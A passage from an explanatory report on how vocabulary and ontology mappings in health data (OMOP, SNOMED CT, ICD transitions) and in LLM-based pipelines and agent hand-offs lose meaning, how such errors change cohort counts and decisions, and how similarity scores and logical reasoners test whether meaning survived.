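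OMOP can link these extra records back to the diagnosis, and each link has a code that should explain the connection. Only one of the 11 links, the one for the cause of the disease, had a suitable standard code. For the others, a researcher writing a query would have to infer the connection from the linked record. Few OMOP tools support such links, and Kohler and colleagues implemented them in only one mapping.

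Across all the archetypes, 87% of elements had no field of their own in the target table. The researchers counted elements that OMOP can store in an extra record together with elements it can't store at all, so the figure is not the share of information lost.

Finally, some OMOP fields have to hold several meanings. The condition status can be "admission diagnosis", "primary diagnosis" or "cause of death", among others, and one illness can be all three. If a patient's pneumonia is both the reason for admission and the primary diagnosis, one hospital may enter the first status and another the second. Both entries are valid, but a search of this field for primary diagnoses would find the patient only at the second hospital. Of the 87 OMOP columns that the mappings used, 35 received more than one kind of information in at least one mapping. In 21 of those 35, the same column received different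 kinds of dates, such as when symptoms appeared and when a doctor noted them.

Two of the researchers sit on openEHR's specification board, and the study measured OMOP against openEHR's level of detail, not the reverse. OMOP's designers kept its tables simple so that researchers could run the same query on millions of records at many hospitals. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge this, but they did not test whether the losses changed any study's results.

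### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to build the missing term in the target. SNOMED CT lets users do this by combining existing concepts under fixed rules, a process called postcoordination. It resembles the formula for AcceptedPaper, except that the result can receive its own code. *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that South Korean hospitals use for this.

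An author starts with a close existing concept, such as "hamartoma of lung" (a benign growth), and adds or changes details, for example which part of the lung is affected. The software offers only the kinds of detail that SNOMED CT's rules permit for that concept. A reasoning program then works out where the new concept belongs in the hierarchy and checks whether an equivalent already exists. This placement is a large advantage over a free-text label, because a search for all lung disorders will find the new concept automatically.

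With the tool, the time to create a concept fell from 12 minutes to 3, and the share of duplicates fell from 0.8% to 0.1%. Rule violations fell from 264 to 75, although the number of concepts more than doubled to 34,401. The developers made this before-and-after comparison themselves, and some of the improvement may have come from the team's growing experience. Even at three minutes each, 34,401 concepts would take about 1,700 hours. The checks cover form more than meaning, so a concept that names the wrong lobe of the lung would pass.

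New concepts also need maintenance, so the team reviews changes to SNOMED CT's rules every month and audits its own concepts every year. A hospital outside the group would not recognise the new codes unless it had received their definitions.

Extending the target solves the problem for everyone who uses it, but requires their agreement. Kohler and colleagues suggest adding openEHR's codes to OMOP's vocabulary, which would fill gaps like the missing heart failure classes but would not fix the structure. OMOP already has about 744 codes for social relationships such as "mother", and the researchers estimate that covering every clinical relationship could take thousands more. Even a small extension creates work. If the second conference database gained an "accepted" field, someone would have to fill it in for 200 papers, and every program that changed a decision would have to update the field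 too.

Keeping the source value takes much less work. A hospital can store "class IIIa" next to OMOP's code for class III, and if OMOP later adds the finer code, someone can redo the mapping without going back to the original records. But a query written for many hospitals will normally use the standard code and ignore the local text. Anyone who reads the text has to know what the hospital meant by it.

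The last option is to record that there is no match. This is the right answer for some terms, but many systems can't give it. At one of the hospital networks, experts decided that 219 surgical terms and 174 diagnostic ones had no valid SNOMED CT concept. Some surgical entries named a body part or a material but no procedure. Park and colleagues had not designed their tool to predict that a term has no match, so it offered candidates for these terms anyway, and a reviewer had to reject them.

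An explicit "no match" keeps a false equivalence out of the data. In the conference example, it would have halted the mailing until the organiser explained which papers to include. In a research database, however, processing continues, and a record with the code 0 won't appear in a search for the condition it describes. All unmatched terms share that code, so nobody can later tell them apart unless the source value is stored beside it.

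## How a mapping error reaches a decision

People usually use only part of an alignment, to translate a query that selects certain records, and then they count those records or act on them. A mapping error changes the result only if it moves records into or out of the selection, and its effect depends on how many it moves. An alignment with 95% of its correspondences right can therefore make a count badly wrong, even if another with many more errors leaves the same count unchanged.

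### Which errors move records

Suppose a hospital wants to find every record of a respiratory infection. If a translation confuses the codes for viral and bacterial pneumonia, the query still returns the same records because both are respiratory infections. If the translation replaces the code for viral pneumonia with the code for lung cancer, the query misses every record of viral pneumonia.

To put this in a formula, let $E$ be the set of codes with wrong mappings, $n_i$ the number of records with code $i$, and $N$ the number of records the query should select. Let $b_i$ be 1 if the error moves those records across the boundary and 0 if it doesn't. If each record has one code, then:

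$$\text{mapping accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|E|}{\text{number of codes}} \qquad \text{query error} = \frac{\sum_{i \in E} b_i\, n_i}{N}$$

The formula for accuracy includes neither $n_i$ nor $b_i$, so accuracy alone can't predict the query error. For example, suppose a database has 10,000 records and 5 of its 100 codes are mapped wrongly. The query should select 5,000 records, including every record with one of those five codes.

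| Share of all records with the five codes | Records affected | Query error if no mapping crosses the boundary | Query error if all five cross it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0% | 2% |
| 40% | 4,000 | 0% | 80% |

Even if mapping accuracy is 95% in every case, the effect of an error depends on the query. An alignment that confuses viral pneumonia with another kind works for a search for respiratory infections but fails for a search for viral pneumonia. A minor error in a common laboratory code can also do more damage than a major error in a rare one, because more queries use the common code.

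Counting patients instead of records usually makes the error smaller, because one patient may have several relevant codes. *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* applies this to links missing from SNOMED CT's own hierarchy. If the hierarchy fails to list concept 1 under the broader concept 2, a search for concept 2 overlooks patients who have only concept 1. With $N_1$ and $N_2$ as the sets of patients that searches for the two concepts find, the recall is:

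$$\text{recall} = \frac{|N_2|}{|N_1 \cup N_2|}$$

Suppose $N_2$ has 1,000 patients and $N_1$ has 200. If no patient is in both sets, recall is 1,000/1,200, or 0.83. If 150 patients are in both, the search misses only 50 patients and recall is 0.95.

When a decision depends on a threshold, a mapping error changes the decision only if it moves the count across that threshold. Suppose a health agency sends extra staff to any region with more than 4,000 cases. In a region with 5,000 cases, a 2% error makes no difference, but in a region with 4,010, missing ten cases (0.25%) would keep the staff away. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in a count. If a mapping wrongly drops 100 patients and wrongly adds 100 others, the total is right, but letters sent to the patients it selects would still go to 100 wrong people.

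### Tests on patient records

Hripcsak, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts*, measured how much translation changes real cohorts. They translated nine concept sets from ICD-9-CM, the billing codes that American hospitals used until 2015, into SNOMED CT. They ran both versions on a New York hospital database with more than 5 million patients. Each cohort included every patient with at least one of the listed codes. The error was the number of patients wrongly added or missed, divided by the number in the original cohort.

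The patients' records had already been converted using mappings that specialists maintain. The researchers varied only how they translated the concept sets. They built some by hand, which took one hour to two days per condition, and generated others automatically from the same mappings. The table shows how many patients were wrongly added or missed for five conditions, based only on records with ICD-9-CM codes.

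| Condition | Patients | Built by hand | Automatic, direct mappings only | Automatic, with all narrower concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 9,887 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heart failure | 75,312 | 0 | 0 | 1,262 (1.7%) |
| Cataract | 50,879 | 50 (0.1%) | 50 (0.1%) | 2,491 (4.9%) |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | 14,399 | 19 (0.1%) | 1,362 (9.5%) | 1,362 (9.5%) |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 9,655 | 0 | 0 | 25,103 (260%) |

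With the hand-built sets, no cohort had an error above 0.15%. The maximum rose to 0.26% when the researchers added records in ICD-10-CM, the newer billing codes. The simple automatic methods had errors of up to 10%, except for one of more than 250% for rheumatoid arthritis. The method that produced it added every concept beneath each mapped one in SNOMED CT's hierarchy. One of the original codes covered "other inflammatory polyarthropathies" as well as rheumatoid arthritis, so the method probably included patients with many other joint diseases.

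The attention deficit cohort shows the effect of record counts most clearly. The original list included a general code for attention deficit disorder in childhood but left out a more specific code for the disorder without hyperactivity. Both codes map to the same SNOMED CT concept, so no query on the translated data can separate them. Including the shared concept wrongly added 1,362 patients, while excluding it missed only 19. The general code was rare because insurers don't pay for it. A person who knew this could choose the smaller error, but the automatic methods always included the concept.

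Vanderbilt's *Mapping of Concepts* gives OMOP's rule that a code with no equivalent should be mapped to a more generic concept, and states that a query in the target vocabulary "will retrieve the same records" as one in the source. That is true when the query is for everything the generic concept covers, but not when it has to separate the codes that now share that concept. Codes for coma in type 1 and type 2 diabetes share one SNOMED CT concept, so a search for either type alone will miss some patients or add some wrong ones.

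Hripcsak and colleagues compare their 0.26% with estimates that 14% of diagnosis codes are wrong before translation and that clinicians enter 0.5% of notes for the wrong patient. They also cite an earlier study by Reich and others, which ran drug-safety analyses before and after such a translation and found minimal changes in the results. On this evidence, a careful translation is a small problem compared with others in the database.

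The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers studied only nine conditions and chose definitions that depended mainly on diagnosis codes. They also compared each cohort with another set of billing codes rather than with the patients' actual diagnoses. They acknowledge that they can't prove the misplaced patients were unimportant to a study.

A larger test had less favourable results. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* describes an attempt to replace lists of Read codes, a British vocabulary, with a single SNOMED CT concept and everything beneath it. This was possible for 257 of 276 diseases. The new definition selected exactly the same patients as the Read codes for 29 diseases and had an F1 above 0.9 for 135, just over half. One concept per disease is a much cruder translation than the hand-built sets in New York, one of which combined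 29 concepts for a heart failure cohort.

Experts' ratings of individual mappings can't replace such tests. In *Lost in transformation*, Nestor, Krishna Murthy and colleagues (2026) asked three kidney specialists whether translated labels kept the meaning of the original billing codes. The specialists rated 39% of the mappings to Phecodes as poor. Phecodes are broad groups of codes for genetic research, and one of them combined 51 kidney codes. The specialists rated none of the mappings to SNOMED CT as poor, but only 35% of the codes had a SNOMED CT mapping, compared with 95% for Phecodes. The study did not measure how the poor mappings affected cohorts. A study of kidney disease in general could use a broad Phecode without losing any patients, but in a study of one inherited kidney disease, the same Phecode might mix the relevant patients with many others.

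### When a country changes its codes

On 1 October 2015, American hospitals switched from ICD-9-CM, with about 14,000 codes, to ICD-10-CM, with about 68,000. The switch was not an AI error, but it shows how much a change in categories can alter national statistics even when the patients stay the same.

Heslin, Owens and colleagues (2017), in *Trends in Opioid-related Inpatient Stays Shifted*, counted hospital stays with any opioid-related diagnosis in 14 states. The count rose 14.1%, from 53,422 in the last quarter of the old system to 60,936 in the first quarter of the new one. The average quarterly increase was 5.0% before the switch and 3.5% after it. Growth of 5.0% would have added about 2,700 stays instead of 7,514.

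Hospitals used new codes for "opioid use, unspecified", which had no equivalent in ICD-9-CM, in 4,041 stays. These codes let a hospital record that a patient used opioids without stating whether this was abuse or dependence. Heslin and colleagues suggest that the new system may capture stays that the old one missed. The higher figure could therefore be more accurate, in which case the difference between the two quarters would be misleading.

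Within the total, stays for adverse effects of opioids taken as treatment rose by 63.2%, while those for abuse fell by 21.1% and those for poisoning by 12.4%. About 40 states had passed Good Samaritan laws, which protect people who call for help when someone overdoses. Heslin and colleagues warn that an analyst who overlooked the switch could draw false conclusions about such laws. In a state whose law took effect that autumn, for instance, an analyst might have credited the law with the fall in poisonings. Recorded poisonings rose by 22.0% among patients aged 65 and over, so the same analyst could have concluded that the law had harmed older people.

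Payments can depend on these categories too. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) examined insurance claims from more than 18 million people from 2010 to 2017, using three systems that group diagnosis codes into categories. In the two more detailed systems, the prevalence of about 16% of categories rose or fell by at least 20% at the switch. One of those two systems, HHS-HCC, helps determine how funds are divided among competing health plans.

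In HHS-HCC, the category for heart attacks rose by 131.5%, mainly because of a 2015 decision to include non-ST-elevation heart attacks, a common type that the system had previously put elsewhere. The other detailed system, AHRQ-CCS, already included that type, and its heart attack category barely changed. Diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92.4% in HHS-HCC, largely because ICD-10-CM has single codes for combinations such as diabetes with low blood sugar. Under the old codes, a doctor recorded the two conditions separately, and the system did not necessarily count one as a complication of the other.

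In the third system, from the World Health Organization, none of the 19 very broad chapters changed by as much as 20%. Fewer codes cross the boundaries of wider categories. For example, a heart attack code that moves from one heart category to another stays within diseases of the circulation.

The change of codes also shows that the quality of individual mappings poorly predicts how much totals change. *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes* notes that more than 90% of the official 2009 mappings from ICD-10-CM back to ICD-9-CM were only approximate, yet about 84% of the detailed categories had no large jump in their totals.

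Ellis and colleagues did not measure whether any health plan received the wrong amount. They note that the Affordable Care Act marketplace divides a fixed sum among plans, which would limit the effect of a change that raised every plan's figures. Plans with unusually many heart attack patients could still have gained at the expense of others.

Other studies found little disruption. *Comparing chronic condition rates using ICD-9 and ICD-10* (Yoon and Chow, 2017) examined 34 chronic conditions in a sample of a million US veterans and found that most were about as common after the switch as before. *Transitions between versions of the International Classification of Diseases* reported that a move from ICD-9-CM to Canada's version of ICD-10 had no significant effect on estimates for most chronic conditions, although an earlier move from ICDA-8 to ICD-9-CM did. Counts of chronic illness may be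 less sensitive to a coding change because patients return many times. Yoon and Chow counted patients over a whole year, so a patient whose first visit received an unexpected code had other chances to enter the count, whereas Ellis and colleagues counted month by month.

### Queries that change without anyone editing them

The meaning of a stored query can change when someone updates the vocabulary it uses. OHDSI, the research network that maintains OMOP, publishes a library of cohort definitions for reuse. *Evaluating the impact of different vocabulary versions on cohort definitions and CDM*, by Dymshyts, DeFalco and colleagues, covers 599 of these definitions and reports that vocabulary updates had affected 343 of them, or 57%. Because of the updates, the definitions picked up 2,665 additional source codes and lost 854. The text of a stored definition stays the same, so a researcher who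 opens it sees no sign of the change.

Some changes were improvements. The old billing code for "excessive or frequent menstruation" once mapped to a very broad concept, "finding of menstrual bleeding". A later version mapped it to a concept with the same meaning, and the library's definition of heavy menstrual bleeding then included the code. The code appears in 29.7 million records in the databases the researchers checked.

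Other changes could cause definitions to miss records without warning. An update moved the concept for weakness from OMOP's conditions to its observations, which are stored in a different table. One definition uses weakness as a possible symptom of transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. Unless someone revises that definition to search both tables, it will miss weakness, which appears more than 166 million times in the same databases.

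The 57% is the share of definitions that changed, not the share with different results, because Dymshyts and colleagues did not run the cohorts. In *How do changes in vocabulary mapping and database release versions affect cohort*, Hardin, Burrows and colleagues ran 437 cohorts in 13 databases and compared the results under vocabularies from February 2024 and February 2025. In the 4,219 published comparisons where the condition or drug appeared, the rate of new cases changed by more than 5% in 236 (5.6%) and by more than 50% in 15 (0.4%).

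The two studies used different sets of definitions and different updates, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that most changes to a definition have little effect on the result. Hardin and colleagues also updated the databases along with the vocabularies, so some of the change in their results may come from new data. The heavy menstrual bleeding cohort was among those that changed most, and a researcher who tracked it over several years could mistake a better mapping for a real rise in cases.

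### Errors that pass through several steps

An error has more chances to spread in a process with several steps than in a single translation, because later steps treat it as correct input. *SINT-Flow* (Korini, 2026) measured this in a five-step system that uses language models to combine several tables into one schema. The system identifies what kind of thing each column describes, matches columns between tables, groups the tables by subject, picks one name for each set of matching columns, and writes the final schema.

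Korini tested it on ten tasks with 93 tables in total. With GPT-5.2, the final assignment of source columns to the new schema had an F1 of 0.84. Of the errors, 71% came from earlier steps, mainly splitting tables and matching columns. The last step caused the other 29%, for example by failing to remove a duplicate column. Splitting was also the source of 65% of the errors in which tables ended up in the wrong group. If the first step doesn't detect that a table of events also describes venues, the third step has no table of venues to group.

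A common rule of thumb multiplies the accuracy of the steps. If each of five steps preserves the meaning of 95% of records, the share that survives all five is:

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.774$$

This calculation assumes that no step repairs an earlier error and that errors are independent, so a record damaged in one step is as likely as any other to be damaged in the next. If all five steps damage the same 5% of records, 95% survive, but only 75% do if each step damages a different 5%. The true figure can be anywhere between 75% and 95%, or higher if later steps repair errors.

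In SINT-Flow, one overlooked subject could cause failures in several later steps. Korini reduced errors by running each step three times and keeping what most runs agreed on. This raised the final F1 from an average of 0.81 to 0.84 with GPT-5.2, and from 0.71 to 0.84 with the smaller Qwen-3.6-27B. But voting can also discard a right answer. In one table of film screenings in parks, only one of the three runs recognised the parks as a separate subject, so the vote dropped them.

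### How relations combine

A mapping often goes through an intermediate vocabulary. One hospital maps its codes to OMOP, another does the same, and someone then uses the two mappings to infer how the hospitals' codes are related. Even if both mappings are correct, they may not contain enough information to determine that relation. In the table, A, B and C are classes with at least one instance each.

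| A and B | B and C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| A is equivalent to B | Any relation | A has the same relation to C as B does |
| A is narrower than B | B is narrower than C | A is narrower than C |
| A is broader than B | B is broader than C | A is broader than C |
| A is narrower than B | B is disjoint from C | A is disjoint from C |
| A is broader than B | B is narrower than C | A and C share at least the instances of B |
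| A is narrower than B | B is broader than C | Nothing |
| A overlaps B | B overlaps C | Nothing |

If AcceptedPaper is narrower than Paper, and Paper is narrower than Document, then every accepted paper is a document. This reasoning holds for any number of such steps, though each step may lose detail.

Mapping a term to a broader one and then to a narrower one doesn't determine how the first and last terms are related. For example, AcceptedPaper is narrower than Paper, which is broader than RejectedPaper, StudentPaper and PrizewinningPaper. But AcceptedPaper has no papers in common with RejectedPaper, overlaps with StudentPaper, and includes every paper in PrizewinningPaper. Only a direct comparison of the first and last terms can tell these cases apart.

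OMOP's rule of choosing a more generic concept therefore works only for mapping detailed codes to broader ones. A researcher can count patients from both hospitals under the shared concept, but software can't safely convert one hospital's detailed code into the other's, because that requires mapping the shared concept back to a more specific code. If a file stores both mappings as plain equivalences, software that reads it can't detect the problem and will make the conversion anyway.

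### Chains of identity links

Equivalence is the most dangerous relation to get wrong, because a chain of equivalences of any length is still an equivalence. On the web, an owl:sameAs link marks entries in two databases as referring to the same thing. Software that follows the standard reads these links in both directions and chains them together, as it does with equivalent classes.

Suppose 50 databases have an entry for the country of Georgia and 50 have one for the American state. Within each group, 49 links connect the entries, the fewest possible. If one false link then joins the two groups, software will treat all 100 entries as the same place. Of the 99 links, 98 are correct, which is a precision of 99%. But together the links imply that 4,950 pairs of entries refer to the same place, and 2,500 of those pairs, more than half, wrongly match the country with the state.

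The number of false pairs a false link creates depends on where the link is. If the false link had attached a single entry for the state to 99 entries for the country, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs, or 2%, would be false. An evaluation that counts links would give both networks the same score. A rule that nothing can be both a country and a state would expose the contradiction, but only if someone had written the rule and the entries recorded which kind of place they describe.

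Columns in SINT-Flow behave in the same way, because the system groups columns that match directly or through other columns. Korini therefore added a review that asks the language model again before a doubtful match can join two groups. This raised the F1 of the column assignments, measured before the final step, from 0.75 to 0.85 with GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.93 with Qwen. In one case, the review separated the web addresses of parks from those of events, which were on the same site and looked alike.

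The review also rejects correct matches, and this problem grows with the number of tables. In one case, it rejected a match between two columns of closing dates because one contained the words "Open Run" instead of a date. The model confirmed fewer of the correct matches as groups became larger. The final F1 with GPT-5.2 fell from 0.83 on 25 tables to 0.69 on 100, and Korini attributes most of the decline to the review.

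### Hand-offs between agents

AI agents that pass work to one another form a similar chain. Suppose the conference organiser asks one agent to arrange a dinner for everyone who wrote an accepted paper. The agent translates this as a list of all 200 papers and sends it to a second agent, which books the tables, and a third, which orders the food. Both follow the list correctly, and neither can tell from it that the organiser meant only 50 of the papers.

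The protocols that agents use to communicate offer little protection. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 of them, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol. Most had good support for delivering messages and checking their format but little for clarifying or verifying what a message means. In the survey's example, someone tells an agent to book a flight to Springfield. A human travel agent would ask which Springfield, but a protocol would deliver the request without a built-in step for asking. Developers can add that step through prompts or their own software, so systems that use these protocols don't necessarily have the same gap. Restricting agents to shared identifiers would make clear which Springfield a message refers to, but the first agent could still choose the wrong one.

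Mistakes do not always grow as agents pass text along. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 experiments in which two or more language models answered a question in turn, each revising the work of those before it. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B. They split each answer into claims and scored each claim from 0 (fully supported by reference facts) to 1 (unsupported). In chains of three models, the average score improved from 0.422 for the first model to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

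Later models therefore removed many unsupported claims but also lost some correct information. This result is much better than the multiplication rule would predict. One likely reason is that every model could check all the earlier answers against the original question. The agents that booked the tables and ordered the food had only the translated list. The experiments also tested general knowledge, where a model may recognise a false statement from its training. It does not know from training which papers a particular conference accepted.

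### From a model's mapping to a changed result

Few studies appear to have directly measured decisions that changed because of a language model's mapping. More work exists on the stage before the decision, where a model writes the query that selects a cohort.

*Richer database context improves LLM-generated EHR phenotyping algorithms* (Ye, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight publicly available AI systems could write database queries to find patients with type 2 diabetes. It compared the patients the queries selected with those selected by an established definition. When the systems had little information about the database, none wrote a query that ran on real records from the University of North Carolina's hospitals. With a detailed description of the database's codes, they all wrote queries that ran, and recall exceeded 0.90. Precision was much lower. F1 was between 0.57 and 0.68,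 which, combined with the high recall, implies that roughly half of the selected patients did not fit the definition.

The earlier failures were easier to notice, since a query that doesn't run selects nobody. The better-informed queries returned plausible lists containing nearly all the right patients. An analyst who looked up a few known diabetics would find them on the list, just as the conference organiser would find a registration form for every accepted author.

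*Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations* tested two leading models on five cohort definitions. Both reproduced the main logic when the definition was structured text but did much worse when they had only a diagram. The paper concludes that poor documentation was a bigger obstacle than the models' ability.

Code lists can also grow too much. *Phecoder* describes a tool that uses embeddings to find diagnosis codes related to a condition. In six studies of psychiatric and neurological conditions, adding its suggestions roughly doubled the typical cohort, and some cohorts grew more than tenfold. The paper presents this as a way to find patients whom earlier lists missed. That may explain some of the growth, but adding a code for a common symptom shared by many other conditions could also increase a cohort tenfold, so cohort size alone doesn't show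 whether the added patients have the condition.

Whether mapping errors change a conclusion depends on whose records they affect. For example, a mapping might lose 40 of the 400 pneumonia cases at two hospitals that have 200 each. If it loses 20 at each hospital, both report 180 and a comparison between them is still right. If it loses all 40 at one hospital, that hospital reports 160 and appears to have 20% fewer cases than the other. A health authority that divides money by caseload would then underfund that hospital.

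*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states the general condition for data that a language model has labelled. Suppose a researcher uses the labels $\hat{Y}$ in place of the true values $Y$ to estimate how an outcome depends on variables $X$. The estimates are unbiased only if the errors average zero for every combination of those variables:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y} - Y \mid X] = 0$$

In the second hospital example, the errors depend on the hospital, so the condition fails for the comparison the authority wants to make. Different models also make different errors, so according to the paper, a study's findings can depend on which model the researcher chose. Two models with the same overall accuracy could support opposite conclusions.

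*Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) comes closest to directly measuring how mapping errors affect later results, in this case research findings. Open-weight models prepared data from surveys that follow people over many years, which involved converting answers into standard categories. The researchers then ran simple regressions on this data and on correctly prepared data, and compared the results. One regression estimated the difference in income at age 32 between people who had been in paid work at 19 and everyone else.

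The worst model, Ministral 3 14B, made a mistake when converting categories. Its programs ran without warnings and its data looked normal, so only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct version revealed the mistake. The coefficient for work at 19 changed from −£38.64 to £10.60, so the group that had appeared to earn less now appeared to earn more. The coefficient for ethnicity rose by £110.83. Both work coefficients are small, and the reversal might not have mattered to a researcher who took their uncertainty into account. With data from the best model, Gemma 4 31B, all six regressions gave exactly the right coefficients.

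## How to test whether meaning survived

The researchers who found the conversion mistake in the survey data had a correct version for comparison. Most projects don't, but they can still compare the translation's wording with the original, check whether the translation implies any contradictions, compare the answers the two versions give, or translate it back. A translation can pass any one of these tests and still fail another.

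### Shared words and similar vectors

The cheapest test counts shared words. The Jaccard index divides the number of words that two texts have in common by the number of different words in both together:

$$J = \frac{|W_1 \cap W_2|}{|W_1 \cup W_2|}$$

Suppose the conference organiser's request is "Invite authors of accepted papers".

| Translation | Shared words | Overlap | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
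| "Invite authors of papers" | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | Too broad |
| "Invite authors of rejected papers" | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | Opposite |
| "Ask everyone whose submission succeeded to attend" | 0 of 12 | 0 | Same |

Both wrong translations beat the correct one, because dropping or replacing a single word barely changes the overlap.

Embeddings handle synonyms better, and a system can accept a translation if its cosine similarity to the original reaches a threshold. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) notes that fine differences in meaning often don't matter in a search for texts on a topic. But a similarity threshold is a poor test of meaning, because a statement and its denial have the same topic. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives the example of "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white". In a long sentence, a negation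 can even score higher than a slight rewording. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) changes "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a sentence of about 50 words on research grants, which gives a similarity of 0.96. Negating the original sentence instead gives 0.98.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a similarity check from a working system of AI agents. The check accepts a rewritten instruction if its similarity to the original is at least 0.60. It accepted all 15 faithful rewrites, but also all 56 that changed the meaning, whose similarities ranged from 0.83 to almost 1. One of these, with a similarity of 0.96, turned an order to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an order to administer it.

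Frias traces the problem to how people edit text. Reversing an instruction usually means changing a word or two, so the reversed sentences in the study had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the originals, compared with about 0.06 for complete rewordings that kept the meaning. A stricter threshold therefore tends to reject good rewordings before it rejects reversals.

Some models' vectors reflect a reversal. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared about as many words with the original, the two best configurations ranked the paraphrase closer to the original 79 to 90% of the time. But the best threshold depended on how much wording the texts shared, so no fixed threshold worked well. Using one of the best models in the system's check did not fix it. The evidence is thin, with ten pairs in each category and one annotator.

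Embedding models also compare numbers poorly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question had two candidate answers that differed only in the number, for example a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, found that two popular models rated 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because both numbers end in ".5". They also tested 24 models on which of two quantities was closer to a third, and even the best was right only 75% of the time.

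Developers still propose such thresholds for new systems. *Scaling Multi-agent Systems* (Fleming, De Saint Marc and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between AI agents and compares the concepts in each message with a shared ontology. If the similarity is high, the message passes unchanged. If it is moderate, the software translates the terms, and if it is low, the software rejects the message. A request that contains Paper in place of AcceptedPaper would probably pass, since Paper is a valid concept. The software improved results by more than 10% on two sets of multi-step questions, but that gain reflects all its functions together, including a shared memory.

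Similarity is also weak evidence for a correspondence that a matching system found by similarity. If the system shortlisted Paper because its vector was close to AcceptedPaper's, comparing the vectors again with the same model will give the same result.

### Contradictions and unintended consequences

A logical test merges the two ontologies with the alignment between them, then uses a reasoner, a program that derives what follows from a set of axioms, to check for unintended consequences. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* distinguishes three conditions that people often confuse.

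| Condition | Requirement | How the conference alignment could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | All the statements can be true together | AcceptedPaper and RejectedPaper are disjoint but both equivalent to Paper, and the database contains papers |
| Coherence | Every class can have instances | The same alignment, before anyone loads any papers |
| Conservativity | No new relation appears between two terms of one ontology | AcceptedPaper is equivalent to Paper and RejectedPaper is narrower than Paper, so every rejected paper is an accepted paper |

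Consistency is the weakest condition, because a class that can't have instances causes no contradiction while it stays empty. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* merges two British standards: IES, which government bodies use to exchange information, and HQDM, a general data model for infrastructure. It treats 13 close matches that an expert had listed between them as equivalences. The merged ontology passes the consistency check, but 100 more classes, including Witness and Customer, can no longer have instances. The merge also implies 218 new relations between terms of the same standard, for example that every investigation is a state.

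All 100 empty classes came from one correspondence. Its target, HQDM's class "participant", was already among 39 HQDM classes that could have no instances. Pointing the correspondence at a more general class fixed the problem. To find such classes early, it helps to run the reasoner on each ontology alone before testing an alignment.

A reasoner can also help determine whether a mapping fails because its relation is too strong or because its target is wrong. Mapping the IES class Entity to "material entity" in the general ontology BFO left 101 classes empty. Weakening the relation from equivalent to narrower still left 100 empty. Only changing the target to "history" left no empty classes.

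OAEI counts such failures in its conference track. What it calls a consistency violation is a class that the merge leaves unable to have instances, so in the terms above it measures coherence. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues give these results for 2025, added up over 21 pairs of ontologies:

| System | F1 | Incoherent alignments | Consistency violations | Conservativity violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
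| ALIN | 0.65 | 7 | 107 | 111 |
| LogMap | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Matcha | 0.63 | 9 | 115 | 90 |
| Agent-OM | 0.61 | 8 | 136 | 101 |
| MDMapper | 0.58 | 3 | 39 | 81 |
| LogMapLt | 0.56 | 3 | 18 | 97 |
| LSMatch | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

LogMap and Agent-OM have close F1 scores, but LogMap has no consistency violations and Agent-OM has 136. LogMap repairs logical conflicts as it matches, which explains much of the difference. One bad correspondence can make it logically impossible for many classes to have members, so the 136 violations are not 136 separate mistakes, and 13 of Agent-OM's 21 alignments had none. Systems that use language models can also produce coherent alignments. In the anatomy track, LogMap-LLM did, while Matcha, which had the highest F1, did not.

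A system can also easily get a clean result by proposing few correspondences, since an empty alignment would have no violations. LSMatch had the fewest violations in the conference track, but it found only 41% of the correspondences in the key.

A person has to check which conservativity violations are errors. OAEI warns that a new relation may be correct even though neither ontology implied it alone. For example, several systems' alignments implied a new relation between PowerPoint_presentation and Document in one conference ontology, which is reasonable because a presentation is a kind of document. Other alignments related Record_of_attendance to City in the same ontology, which makes no sense.

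The greater weakness is that a reasoner can find only contradictions with axioms that somebody wrote. IES has 511 classes and no axiom that makes any two of them disjoint, so a reasoner using IES alone can find very few contradictions. The faulty registration request would also pass, because the merge with only the false equivalence between AcceptedPaper and Paper is consistent, coherent and conservative.

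Rovai (2026), in *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub*, measured what logical checks and human review each contribute. He aligned IES with 13 other ontologies, several of them about buildings, and the raw alignments had 526 conservativity violations. An automatic step checked each correspondence against the two class hierarchies and weakened relations that were too strong. This removed all the violations but did not make any empty class usable again. Human review alone, which removed pairs that shared a name but not a meaning, left 73 violations. With both steps, 11 of the 12 pairs of ontologies that shared terms were coherent and conservative.

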